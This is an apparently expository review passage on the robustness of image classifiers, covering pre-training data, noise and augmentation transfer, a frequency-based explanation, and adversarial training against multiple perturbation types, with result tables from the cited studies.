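To test the effect of variety within a class, researchers grouped ImageNet's classes into 16 broad ones, such as "bird" and "furniture". Each broad class contained pictures from 4 of ImageNet's original classes in the narrow version and from 12 in the wide version, with the total number of pictures unchanged. Tripling the variety did not improve robustness. A similar experiment with iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, gave the same result.

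Although the final task involves only animals, networks pre-trained on objects such as furniture and vehicles were about as robust as networks pre-trained on animals, and slightly less accurate. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that any reasonably varied set of classes teaches a network to ignore the same irrelevant changes. It still mattered that the pictures looked natural, since computer-generated fractals gave a much smaller benefit. Realistic pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion helped as much as real photographs when 150,000 pictures were used, and slightly less at 1.2 million.

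The effect of quantity is compatible with the earlier finding that more data from the same source does not change effective robustness, because the two findings concern different stages of training. In the earlier experiments, the extra pictures came from the distribution on which the model's ordinary accuracy was measured, so they moved the model along its line. Here the extra pictures were used before fine-tuning and came from a different distribution, and they moved the model from the line for networks without pre-training towards the line for pre-trained ones. This effect levels off. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's CLIP networks, pre-trained on 400 million pictures, were on the same line as networks pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million.

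Ramanujan and colleagues' finding that variety did not help is also compatible with Kempf and colleagues' results, because the two studies varied different things. Adding more breeds of dog or types of chair to a set of photographs does not add a new domain, whereas Kempf and colleagues' gains came from adding drawings to the training set when the test images were drawings. Ramanujan and colleagues did not try the equivalent for wildlife cameras, which might be adding pictures taken at night or with the subject half hidden by leaves.

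Their conclusions may also be specific to iWildCam. When they fine-tuned networks on one DomainNet domain and tested them on another, ImageNet pre-training made no clear difference to effective robustness for most pairs. The main exception was fine-tuning on infographics and testing on sketches, where pre-training helped. Grouping the pre-training images into 232 classes instead of 1,000 removed this benefit, although it had made only a slight difference on iWildCam.

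## Experiments that train on one distortion and test on others

Synthetic distortions are much easier to control than web images, which are hard to sort cleanly into photographs and renditions. Researchers can add noise of a known strength to training photographs, then test the network on blur, fog or any other distortion. Such experiments are also the most direct way to check whether gaining robustness to one change reduces robustness to another.

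### Two kinds of noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of nine versions of the pictures. One version was the ordinary colour photographs. Six others were greyscale, low in contrast, blurred, rotated, filtered to leave only fine detail, or scrambled with phase noise, which shifts the wave patterns that make up an image. The last two had either uniform noise, which changes every pixel's brightness by a random amount within fixed limits, or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

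A few people also labelled distorted pictures, seeing each for a fifth of a second. Each specialised network was consistently far more accurate than they were on the distortion it had trained on. On other distortions, the specialised networks were sometimes slightly better than the network trained on ordinary photographs and sometimes worse. In the hardest case, pixel noise, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance (6.25% with 16 categories) on uniform noise, and a network trained on uniform noise did no better on salt-and-pepper noise.

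Geirhos and colleagues then trained two more networks, each on eight of the nine versions, leaving out one kind of pixel noise. Both reached high accuracy on all eight, so a single ResNet-50 can learn many distortions without losing accuracy on one to gain it on another. But they correctly labelled only 11% to 14% of the pictures with the noise left out of their training, whereas a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

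Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise look much alike to people, but this claim rests on informal comparisons because the study has no human data for salt-and-pepper noise. The test with uniform noise was also harder than a test with noise alone, because Geirhos and colleagues first converted the pictures to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30%.

### Milder noise and wider transfer

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a much more encouraging result. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of the pictures in each batch and leaving the other half clean. Its accuracy on Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C rose from 29% to 58%. Its average accuracy on the twelve distortions other than noise also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%, while its accuracy on clean photographs fell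 only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

Accuracy improved on nine of those twelve distortions. It rose from 27% to 38% on glass blur, from 45% to 55% on pixelation and from 53% to 62% on JPEG compression. It stayed the same on changed brightness and contrast, and fell from 46% to 44% on fog.

Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 experiments used far stronger noise. The images' reduced contrast probably added to its effect, since the same noise hides more of a faint picture than of a clear one. Starting from a trained network also seems to matter, because Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained from scratch with noise. The tests also differed. The near-chance scores of 2018 were for heavy noise of an unfamiliar kind, while most of ImageNet-C consists of other distortions at a range of strengths, and an ordinary ResNet-50 still classifies many of those pictures correctly.

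### The frequency explanation

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation, based on spatial frequency, of why noise training helps with some distortions and hurts with others.

Any image can be written as a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions. Broad stripes have a low spatial frequency, meaning brightness changes slowly across the image, and they make up large areas of light and dark, such as a bright sky above a dark field. Fine stripes have a high frequency and make up details that change from one pixel to the next, such as fur, grain and crisp edges. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each pattern an image contains. Photographs contain much more of the low frequencies because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

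An example with two neighbouring pixels shows how noise affects low and high frequencies. The sum of the pixels is the low-frequency part, and their difference is the high-frequency part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pixels are 0.60 and 0.62 in a picture of a cat and 0.30 and 0.33 in a picture of a dog. The sums are 1.22 and 0.63, which are 0.59 apart, while the differences are 0.02 and 0.03, which are only 0.01 apart. On clean pictures, a network could use either the sum or the difference to tell the cat from the dog. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel gives both the sum and the difference noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The gap between the sums is about four times this, so the sum remains useful, but the gap between the differences is lost in the noise. A network trained on such pictures learns to rely on the sum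 and ignore the difference.

Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs have little high-frequency content, so the noise hides fine detail first. Training on noisy photographs therefore reduces the weight the network gives to fine detail, as with the unreliable cue in the earlier example with two noisy cues. The network then does better on other distortions that mainly disturb fine detail, including pixelation and several kinds of blur.

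Fog and changes in contrast mainly disturb the low frequencies. Fog adds a pale haze across the whole picture, and lower contrast brings the light and dark areas closer to the same grey. An ordinary network can still make some use of fine detail, but a network trained on noise has learned to ignore it.

Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, the counterpart of ImageNet-C for the small CIFAR-10 pictures. The table gives accuracy for some of the distortions, averaged over five strengths. AutoAugment is a varied mixture of simple image operations. For each row of the last column, Yin and colleagues trained a new network on every distortion they could apply to the training pictures except the one in that row.

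| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment | All other distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 93.4% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 81.4% | 88.1% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 92.3% | 95.0% |
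| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% | 90.2% |

Training on noise raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points on shot noise and lowered it by about 25 on contrast. Average accuracy over all 15 distortions still rose from 77.3% to 82.9%, which on its own would suggest a more robust network. A score that compares errors on each distortion with the ordinary network's errors improved by only about 2%, mainly because the error rate on fog nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%.

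More direct tests also support the explanation. When Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to the test pictures, the noise-trained network did much better than the ordinary one at high frequencies but worse at the very lowest. When they added random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. Adversarial training produced a similar bias towards low frequencies.

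Yin and colleagues also forced a network to rely on low frequencies by filtering the fine detail out of every picture. This network never trained on noise, yet it showed much the same trade-off. Its accuracy rose to 74.5% on shot noise, and from 72.7% to 89.3% on Gaussian blur, but fell to 81.9% on fog and 69.2% on contrast. Because the filter changed nothing else, this is good evidence that the loss of fine detail causes the trade-off.

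The size of the trade-off depends on how the noise training is done. On ImageNet pictures, Yin and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 lost about 10 points on fog and 9 on contrast, while Rusak and colleagues' network lost 2 on fog and none on contrast. Yin and colleagues added noise of random strength to every training picture, whereas Rusak and colleagues used one fixed strength and left half of the pictures clean. The clean half may have led the network to keep using fine detail whenever it was visible, much like the rule in the two-cue example that detects the shift and switches weights. Neither study tested this.

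### More varied augmentation

Yin and colleagues tested whether training on low-frequency noise protects a network against fog, as it should if networks become robust by ignoring the frequencies that training disturbs. They used random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as CIFAR-10-C's simulated fog. The training made the network more robust to low-frequency wave patterns but less accurate on fog of every strength. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the heaviest. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to do without high frequencies but not without low ones, which make up most of a photograph. The frequency account therefore explains the damage from noise training well, but developers can't use it to choose what to train on instead.

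Yin and colleagues propose more variety as the remedy. They trained a network with AutoAugment, whose operations come from an automatic search for whatever gives the best accuracy on clean pictures, but removed the brightness and contrast operations because both are in the test. The network beat the ordinary one on 14 of the 15 distortions, including fog and contrast, and was slightly worse on pixelation. On shot noise, however, it gained far less than the network trained on noise. It was also still less robust than the ordinary network at some frequencies.

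Training on all the other distortions also raised accuracy on the missing one in 12 of the 13 cases that Yin and colleagues could test. On impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels much as salt-and-pepper noise does, accuracy rose from 54% to 90%. The 2018 networks had a similarly wide training set but stayed near chance on the missing noise. One likely reason for the difference is the severity of the 2018 noise. Another is that the training set in Yin and colleagues' experiment usually included several distortions similar to the missing one, such as two other kinds of noise or three other kinds of blur.

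Adding a second type of augmentation can also undo some of the gains from the first. When Rusak and colleagues added stylised pictures to training with noise, accuracy rose from 44% to 57% on fog and from 39% to 53% on contrast. But it fell from 47% to 41% on defocus blur and from 42% to 36% on zoom blur, which removed most of the gain from noise on defocus blur and all of it on zoom blur. Average accuracy over all 15 distortions rose from 49% to 52%.

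### Similarity between augmentation and distortion

Training pictures can contain distortions similar to the test distortions even when the exact test distortions are left out. For example, one AugMix operation reduces the number of colours in a picture, and Rusak and colleagues note that the result looks like JPEG compression. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured how much such similarities matter.

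They describe an alteration t, whether it is an augmentation or a test distortion, by the average change it causes inside a network:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

Here g(x) is the list of numbers the network computes for picture x just before it assigns a label. Two alterations are similar if their lists f(t) are close. To compare a whole augmentation scheme with a distortion, Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 alterations from the scheme and measured the distance from the distortion to the nearest one.

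They used the nearest alteration rather than the average because a few relevant training pictures can be enough for a network to handle a distortion. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures had that noise.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 augmentation schemes, one for each combination of nine simple operations. For 12 of CIFAR-10-C's 15 distortions, networks generally made fewer errors when their training scheme was closer to the distortion, with a rank correlation between distance and error above 0.6. Distance predicted error poorly for some distortions, including brightness.

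The similarities it found are not always obvious from the names. Overlaying copies of a picture shifted sideways produces something like motion blur. Networks trained with such geometric operations did much better on motion blur than the ordinary network, while colour operations gave no benefit. Glass blur moves pixels around at random and behaves more like noise than like other blurs, which may be why the noise training of Rusak and colleagues helped more with glass blur than with any other blur.

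A method can therefore do well on ImageNet-C because its augmentations resemble that set's distortions. To test for this, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new distortions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. They chose the distortions before looking at how any augmentation method performed. The table gives error rates, and its last column compares each method's improvement on the two sets, relative to ordinary training.

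| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar distortions | Share of the improvement that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylised pictures | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
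| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Every method still beat ordinary training on average, but by a smaller margin. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to one square of the picture, was practically tied with AugMix on ImageNet-C, but AugMix was more than 4 points better on the new set. The adversarial noise in the table is a refinement of noise training by Rusak and colleagues, in which a second network learns the noise that causes the most classification errors. Its advantage over ordinary training shrank by more than half, and it raised the error on one distortion, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, from 49.4% to 56.9%. The broad transfer that Rusak and colleagues found therefore seems to depend partly on which distortions are in ImageNet-C.

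Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness came mainly from their design, their size or extra data. These did not do consistently worse on the new set, so it is not simply harder. The error of a network pre-trained on a billion Instagram pictures rose from 38.1% to 39.2%, while that of a small vision transformer fell from 44.5% to 41.1%. But with only ten distortions, the choice of which to include affects the ranking. Without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been practically no better than ordinary training.

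In these results, the broader schemes generally kept more of their advantage than the noise-based ones. Mintun and colleagues also explain this by similarity, since a scheme with many kinds of alteration is more likely to include one close to a new distortion. Adding dissimilar alterations did little harm as long as a similar one was present. This matches what Kempf and colleagues found when they added whole domains to a training set.

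### Shifts in style, camera and country

Most of the distortions described so far change texture, colour or sharpness. *The Many Faces of Robustness* tested whether the same methods help with natural shifts. Besides the renditions and shopfronts described earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs and rearranged a set of clothing photographs so that the size, visibility and viewpoint of the clothes differed between training and testing.

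| Method | ImageNet-C | Blurry photographs | ImageNet-A | Renditions | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | Helped | Helped | Helped | Helped | Little or no benefit |
| Self-attention layers | Helped | Helped | Helped | Little or no benefit | Little or no benefit |
| Varied augmentation | Helped | Helped | Little or no benefit | Helped | Little or no benefit |
| Pre-training on more photographs | Helped | Helped | Helped | Little or no benefit | Little or no benefit |

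Self-attention layers let distant parts of a picture influence each other, as in a vision transformer. No method in the table helped on all five tests, but using a larger network came closest. With no new data, ResNet-152 had an error rate of 58.7% on renditions, about the same as a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures.

Every method that helped on ImageNet-C's artificial distortions also helped on the real blurry photographs. This seems to conflict with the survey by Taori and colleagues, in which robustness to distortions barely predicted robustness on new photographs. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the two studies may have compared different things. Training on altered pictures should help with a natural shift that resembles the alterations. Real blur looks like artificial blur, but ImageNetV2's photographs do not look like noisy or foggy versions of ImageNet's.

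On the clothing photographs, the average score fell from 77.6 out of 100 on ordinary test pictures to 55.1 on the shifted ones. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K gave the highest shifted score, 58.3, but it raised both scores by 3.2 points, so the gap did not narrow. Blanking out random rectangles during training, which imitates partly hidden clothes, raised the score on heavily hidden clothes from 41.2 to 42.6. Training on stylised pictures, which do not imitate hidden clothes, raised it to 43.2. How closely the training pictures resemble the shifted ones is therefore not a reliable guide to what will help. The stylised pictures also raised the score on large items by 3.5 points and lowered it on small ones by 1.8.

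In the shopfront tests, a change of location raised error far more than a change of camera or year. An ordinary ResNet-50 mislabelled 27.2% of North American shopfronts from the same year and camera as its training pictures. The error was 28.6% with an older camera and at most 28.3% for pictures from earlier years, but 56.7% for France. AugMix, the best of the augmentations, reduced the French error only to 55.4%, while DeepAugment and training on stylised pictures raised it slightly.

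French shopfronts differ from North American ones in their architecture and design, and none of these augmentations reproduces those differences. Hendrycks and colleagues could keep each copy of the data for only 30 days, so they tested only augmentation on it. Their result shows that distorting North American photographs does not prepare a network for French ones, but it leaves open whether training on shopfronts from several more countries would.

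### Weaker and stronger versions of one shift

The strength of a shift can matter as much as its type. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added Gaussian noise at ten levels of strength to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained networks only on clean digits and those with the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 algorithms designed for unfamiliar domains. The table shows results at three stronger levels, averaged over the three versions of each combination of method and network that did best at level 4.

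| Training method and network | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small convolutional network | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| VREx, small convolutional network | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% |
| Ordinary, ResNet-50 | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| VREx, ResNet-50 | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

With one more level of noise, the small, ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell by 30 points. The ResNet-50 classified nearly all the digits correctly at level 4 but little more than half at level 6. The best method also depended on the network. VREx, one of the special algorithms, was clearly better than ordinary training in the small network and far worse in the ResNet-50. More generally, the networks that did best under mild noise were often significantly worse than others under strong noise, so testing at one strength can lead to choosing the wrong network for another. Li and colleagues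 saw the same pattern with photographs they made darker and grainier. Adding more noise levels to the training set reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Training on strong noise largely prepared a network for weaker noise in an experiment by Rusak and colleagues. They trained it on clean pictures and pictures with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is weaker, from 0.08 to 0.38, and accuracy on it doubled to 58%. A network trained on exactly those weaker strengths reached 67%, but it did worse on distortions other than noise (45.2% compared with 47.1%). In this case, training on a wider range of noise strengths did not improve robustness to other distortions.

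Li and colleagues found that the effect of training on strongly shifted pictures depends on the task. In some of their experiments, it made networks robust to all the milder shifts, but in others it helped only a little and could even lower accuracy on the milder shifts. Besides noise and darkness, they tested digits rotated by up to 80 degrees. Rotation may differ from noise because a feature that is visible under heavy noise is usually visible under light noise too, while a digit turned by 80 degrees has its strokes in different places from one turned by 40. A network that has learned upright and strongly rotated digits has therefore not necessarily learned anything that fits the positions between them.

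Broad pre-training did not remove this sensitivity. Li and colleagues adapted CLIP models to new tasks, and the models often reached very high accuracy on unshifted pictures. But when the pictures shifted in a way that is rare in web data, even mildly, the CLIP models lost disproportionately more accuracy than networks trained from scratch. Further training on that shift made the CLIP models considerably more robust in general.

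### Single and combined shifts

One study appears to contradict much of this. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained and tested more than 100,000 models and concluded that a model that improves on one shift tends to improve on others.

Jeon and colleagues used datasets in which every picture has several labelled properties, such as the object's shape, colour and size and the colour of the background. They created three kinds of shift by choosing which pictures went into the training set. In a spurious correlation, two properties are linked in training, so all the squares might be red and all the hearts blue. In what they call low data drift, some values are rare in training, so there might be very few red objects. In an unseen data shift, a value is missing from training, so blue objects might appear only in the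 test. They also combined these shifts, for example by linking shape to object colour while leaving out one background colour. The test set contained all the properties in equal and independent proportions. Five of these datasets, with 33 training sets each, and three real-world datasets with their own shifts gave 168 pairs of training and test data.

The 26 methods they compared on these data included larger networks, augmentations such as AugMix and AutoAugment, IRM, and algorithms for removing spurious correlations. Methods that beat the baseline on one kind of shift tended to beat it on the others, even if they were designed for just one. Simple augmentations did best overall. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the rest, adding easier ones made little difference.

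Most of the conflict comes from two different meanings of "carrying over". Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on one distortion and tested it on another. Jeon and colleagues applied each method separately to every training set, so their result means that a method that works well on one problem tends to work well on others. Both results can be true, because AugMix can work well on both a dataset with a spurious colour and one with a missing colour even if training on salt-and-pepper noise is useless against uniform noise.

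The methods and measurements differ as well. The augmentations that did best are broad mixtures of operations, and such mixtures also kept more of their advantage on the dissimilar distortions of Mintun and colleagues. Nobody would expect the same from a network trained on a single kind of noise. The main comparison by Jeon and colleagues also averages over several collections and properties. This makes a general tendency easier to see but can hide losses in particular cases, as the average over CIFAR-10-C's distortions hid the loss on fog. Li and colleagues, however, cite work from 2022 in which algorithms that beat ordinary training on one type of shift often did poorly on another.

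Jeon and colleagues also tested large pre-trained models, from CLIP to GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024, without further training. The models did well on the simple collections despite the shifts, but their accuracy dropped sharply on complex real-world pictures. They never trained on the skewed collections, so their scores measure how well they recognise the test pictures, not whether learning to cope with one shift helped them with another.

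## Experiments with adversarial training

Adversarial training uses perturbations found by searching for changes that make the network err, so they depend on the network, unlike noise, blur and fog. The experimenter defines exactly which changes the search may use, so these experiments can test precisely whether resisting one kind of change makes a network worse at resisting another. This trade-off has been proved in one simple case.

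### The search and the update

Adversarial training tries to solve a problem with two parts:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, xᵢ and yᵢ for a training picture and its label, L for the loss, and Δ for the set of allowed perturbations. The inner part is a search for the perturbation δ in Δ with the highest loss. The usual method, projected gradient descent, calculates how the loss changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker, then takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the allowed set, the method moves back to the nearest allowed picture. After tens of steps, the outer part updates the weights on the altered picture, as ordinary training does on an unaltered one.

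In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) justify this update with a classical theorem. The theorem holds exactly only if the search finds the worst perturbation, which it rarely does in practice. A network may therefore learn to make the search fail without becoming robust, so careful researchers test it with several different attacks.

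Most studies define the set of allowed changes by one of three limits. An ℓ∞ (l-infinity) set limits the change to each pixel value. With a limit of 0.03, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), every value may change by up to 0.03. An ℓ1 set limits the sum of the sizes of the changes, so a limit of 12 lets an attacker change 12 values from black to white if the rest stay the same. An ℓ2 set limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which penalises large individual changes more than ℓ1 does but doesn't limit each one separately as ℓ∞ does.

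These sets allow very different pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so changing each by 0.03 gives a total change of about 92, far above an ℓ1 limit of 12. Changing a single value from black to white stays within that ℓ1 limit but exceeds the ℓ∞ limit. Spatial attacks move the picture's contents instead of recolouring them, for example by slightly rotating or shifting the whole picture, or by smoothly stretching parts of it.

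### A case where two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to one of these sets can rule out robustness to another. They used artificial data with a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and that each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03y plus normal noise of variance 1. A rule that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, while one that adds up the weak features is right 99.9% of the time because the noise largely cancels out.

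An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.06 can move the average of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, so that together they point to the wrong label, but it hardly affects the strong feature. An ℓ1 perturbation of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it can change the sum of the weak features, which averages 300 in size, by at most 2. The rule that uses the strong feature therefore withstands only the ℓ∞ attack, and the rule that sums the weak features withstands only the ℓ1 attack.

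The proof covers every possible classifier. The ℓ∞ attack reverses the weak features of an example labelled +1, leaving it with a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. The ℓ1 attack produces the same combination by flipping the strong feature of an example labelled −1. The two altered examples have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks must therefore add up to 100%, so on average it does no better than guessing.

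The two hospitals that label the same scan differently pose the same obstacle, except that here the attacks create the ambiguity. A larger network or more data would not remove it. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ perturbations and small rotations. They caution that their data are much simpler than real pictures, so the proof shows that such conflicts are possible but does not establish that they occur in photographs.

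### Training on several perturbation types

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on real pictures with one or two perturbation types. For joint training, they computed a perturbation of each type for every picture, then trained either on both or only on the one with the higher loss. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of about 0.016 and an ℓ1 limit of about 7.8. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if the network withstands both types. The last row comes from Maini and colleagues, who later tested their own method under similar conditions.

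| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Joint, both perturbations | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Joint, worse perturbation | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| Joint, combined search | 92.0% | 66.8% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

On these pictures, a network could be robust to both kinds of perturbation to some extent. Training on ℓ1 perturbations alone raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from zero to 53.4%. But the jointly trained networks did worse on each type than a network trained on that type alone. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict at all, one network could match both of these single-type networks and withstand both attacks on up to 66.2% of the pictures, compared with the 61.1% that Tramèr and Boneh achieved.

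Training on rotations and shifts transferred less well. A network trained only on these changes classified about 83% of pictures correctly when attacked with them, but none under ℓ∞ attack. Training on both kinds of attack raised accuracy against the worse of the two to 65.7%. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine a weaker rotation with a weaker ℓ∞ perturbation, so training on the two changes separately did not fully protect the network against a mixture of them. Combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

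The worst results came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that ordinary networks label almost perfectly. Specialists withstood ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on 91%, 79% and 72% of the digits, but the best joint network withstood all three on only 52%. Part of the cause was that the search for attacks failed, because the networks had learned to ignore pixel changes below a threshold of about 0.3. The loss is flat there, so a search that follows its slope has no direction to take. Attacks that don't use the slope still succeeded. The ℓ∞ specialist scored 78% against a slope-following ℓ2 attack but 14% against one that used only the network's answers.

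Maini and colleagues argued that poor searches accounted for much of the apparent conflict, because separate ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 searches each explore only their own set. Their method, multi steepest descent, runs a single search that tries a step of each type at every stage and keeps the one that raises the loss most. On MNIST, it reached 58.4% accuracy against all three types, compared with 42.1% for their best result with the earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, they tested with larger perturbations and more thorough attacks than Tramèr and Boneh had used.

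| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Joint, all perturbations | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Joint, worst perturbation | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Joint, combined search | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

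The combined search came within 3 points of the ℓ∞ specialist on ℓ∞ and did slightly better than the ℓ2 specialist on ℓ2. Both groups attacked only 1,000 test images per network, which gives each score a margin of error of about 3 points, so these small differences could be due to chance. The improvement from 40.6% to 47.0% is less likely to be. The ℓ1 specialist is a poor baseline because it had learned to resist only the search it trained with. It scored 69.1% against that search and 7.9% against all the ℓ1 attacks together.

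Better joint training reduced the conflict on CIFAR-10, but it left accuracy on unaltered images 9 points below that of the model trained only against ℓ2 perturbations.

Recent work has moved to larger datasets such as ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports that its method withstood all three types on 39.65% of the pictures there, compared with 35.84% for multi steepest descent. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 73.58%. The method combines several specialised subnetworks and weights them according to the input, similar to the rule in the two-cue example that detects the shift and switches weights. It also did better than the single-network method on CIFAR-100, though only by 18.23% to 15.21%. *S2O* (2026) instead adds a penalty based on the statistics of the weights to an existing joint method, and claims the best accuracy so far against all three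 types on CIFAR-10.

Joint training that computes every type of perturbation for every picture needs more computation with each added type. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) avoids this by picking one type at random for each small batch of pictures. Its experiments include joint ℓ∞ and ℓ1 training on the full ImageNet training set of 1.28 million pictures.

Many networks considered robust have been tested only on the type of perturbation they were trained on. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially robust models, with several types of perturbation instead of ℓ∞ alone. On average, their accuracy was 23.5 points lower against the worst type than against ℓ∞. For the networks trained on ℓ∞ perturbations, ℓ1 attacks consistently reduced accuracy the most.

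### Attacks left out of training

Joint training helps only with attacks that the developer thought of. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested how far robustness to one type of attack carries over to others. They trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against one of five types of attack, at a range of strengths. The types were ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, elastic warps, and changes to the numbers that JPEG compression uses to store a picture. They then tested every network on every type.

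Training on strong elastic warps made networks better at resisting strong warps but less accurate against all the other attacks. Compared with ℓ∞ training, ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy against everything else. Kang and colleagues stress that testing at a single strength can mislead, since an attack may look harmless only because the experimenter chose a weak version of it.

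Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) followed this with *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which reserves six attacks for testing: ℓ1, elastic warps, JPEG changes, and adversarial versions of fog, snow and a striped noise pattern. Their score is a network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy they could get by training on that attack. The table lists some of their networks, with the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

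| Training | Unaltered accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Average score on the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, limit 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |
| ℓ∞ limit 16 and ℓ2 limit 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Mild ℓ∞ training tripled the score on unseen attacks. Raising the perturbation limit from 4 to 16 improved the score on ℓ∞ attacks by 17 points but lowered the score on unseen attacks by 5. The loss of ordinary accuracy can't fully explain this drop, because the network with the strongest ℓ2 training lost even more ordinary accuracy and still scored 50.5 on unseen attacks. Strong ℓ∞ training seems to fit the network to that one type of attack.

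Adding ℓ∞ to ℓ2 training doubled the computation but raised the best unseen score only from 50.7 to 50.9, so the second perturbation type added almost no general robustness on this test. ℓ2 training helped with every unseen attack except fog. Yin and colleagues found that training with noise also worsened performance on fog.

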